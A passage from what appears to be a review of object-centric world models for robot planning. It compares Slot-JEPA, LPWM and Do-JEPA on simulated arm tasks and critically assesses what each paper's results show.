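Some of Slot-JEPA's advantage in the other environments has little to do with prediction. In the rooms and mazes, its transport cost penalises paths through walls. In unfamiliar environments, it first takes random actions to fill its memory.

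The second test used a simulated Franka arm with three cameras. The predictors were trained on DROID, a collection of recordings from real robot arms, but Wen and colleagues did not run the planner on a physical arm.

| Model | Reach | Pick | Rotate | Place | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA 2.1, patches | 13 of 18 | 19 of 30 | 6 of 30 | 0 of 30 | 38 of 108 |
| The same with Slot-JEPA's memory predictor | 16 of 18 | 22 of 30 | 13 of 30 | 12 of 30 | 63 of 108 |
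| Slot-JEPA | 18 of 18 | 27 of 30 | 25 of 30 | 23 of 30 | 93 of 108 |

The memory predictor raised success from 35% to 58% without slots. Switching to slots, masks and the transport cost together raised it to 86%. The patch models failed more often even though, on the rotating and placing tasks, they received the target's true position until the gripper was within 30 cm. This is the strongest result for object latents in planning so far, but the experiment does not separate the effects of the slots and the transport cost. In the reaching task, using the masks without the transport cost lowered success from 100% to 89%.

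The researchers also checked whether the planning cost tracked real progress. For images taken after each action, Slot-JEPA's cost had a rank correlation of 0.79 to 0.89 with the gripper's distance from its goal, depending on the camera, compared with 0.35 to 0.53 for V-JEPA 2.1. The costs Slot-JEPA predicted before acting also agreed better with those measured afterwards, with correlations of 0.67 to 0.87, compared with 0.51 to 0.61 for V-JEPA 2.1. This is partial evidence that Slot-JEPA predicts one step ahead more faithfully. However, the distance was measured for the gripper rather than the object, and each model's predictions were compared using its own cost.

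Optimal transport helps most when the object is far from its goal. In the row of cells, moving from four cells away to three lowers the cost by 7, while moving from one cell away to the goal lowers it by only 1. The arm's images are 24 patches wide, so if an image showed a metre of table, each patch would cover about 4 cm. Soft masks can register smaller movements, but a one-millimetre shift may barely change the cost, even when it decides whether a grasp holds. Wen and colleagues also acknowledge that a slot may merge or split objects, which limits reasoning about particular parts and contact points.

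### Acting from predicted particles

LPWM, the particle model by Daniel and colleagues, controls a simulated arm without searching. Given a goal image, it samples a future in which the particles move towards the goal. A small network then converts the particles' latent actions into commands for the arm. The arm carries out these commands, and the process repeats.

In the first test, the arm had to push one, two or three cubes to their goals. LPWM succeeded in 93%, 74% and 62% of trials, respectively. EC Diffuser, an imitation method that also represents objects separately, scored 95%, 92% and 89%. It used a separately trained policy for each number of cubes, while LPWM used one model for all three. Daniel and colleagues write that LPWM beat all the remaining methods, but a second imitation method averaged 67% with three cubes, above LPWM's 62%. That method's results varied widely.

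The other test involved drawers, buttons and other objects. LPWM scored higher than the HIQL policy on the first task (100% to 80%) and the third (89% to 61%), but much lower on the second (6% to 81%). It failed on the two longest tasks. The paper shows an imagined trajectory that closely resembles the arm's actual movements, but it does not measure the difference.

LPWM's evidence from real robots comes from video prediction. On the Sketchy recordings, its LPIPS image error was 0.070, compared with 0.275 for PlaySlot, a slot-based model that uses a single latent action for the whole scene. PlaySlot's predicted objects drifted and blurred. Both models inferred their latent actions from the real video, so the test does not measure how well they predict the results of a robot's commands.

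One object may span several particles, as *Hierarchical Entity-centric Reinforcement Learning with Factored Subgoal Diffusion* (2026) notes of a similar model. A planner that compared particles with a goal image could therefore count the same block more than once.

### Measuring what an action changes

Resani and Shi (2026), in *Do-JEPA*, compare predictions with the physical effect of an action. They save the complete state of a simulator and run it twice, once with the action and once without it. The effect is the difference between the two results:

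Δz = zᵃ − z⁰

Suppose the red block moves 3 cm when pushed and stays still otherwise. A model that predicts 3 cm in both cases is perfectly accurate on a recording of the push, but it predicts that the push has no effect. A planner using this model would score pushing no higher than doing nothing. Ordinary prediction error does not reveal the mistake, and neither does hiding a slot, which changes the model's input but not what happens in the scene.

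Training on these differences reduced the error in LeWM's predicted physical effects by 13.5% compared with a version that trained on the same runs separately. In a synthetic system with four objects and three irrelevant variables, a model trained to identify which object an action affected first was right in 99.95% of cases. A model required only to pick a single variable picked an irrelevant one every time.

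These results do not compare slots learned from images with a holistic latent, because LeWM has no slots and the synthetic system was given its objects. In a simulator, researchers could make that comparison by starting paired runs from the same state and checking how far each model predicts the red block will move. On a real table, nobody can restore exactly the same state for the second run.
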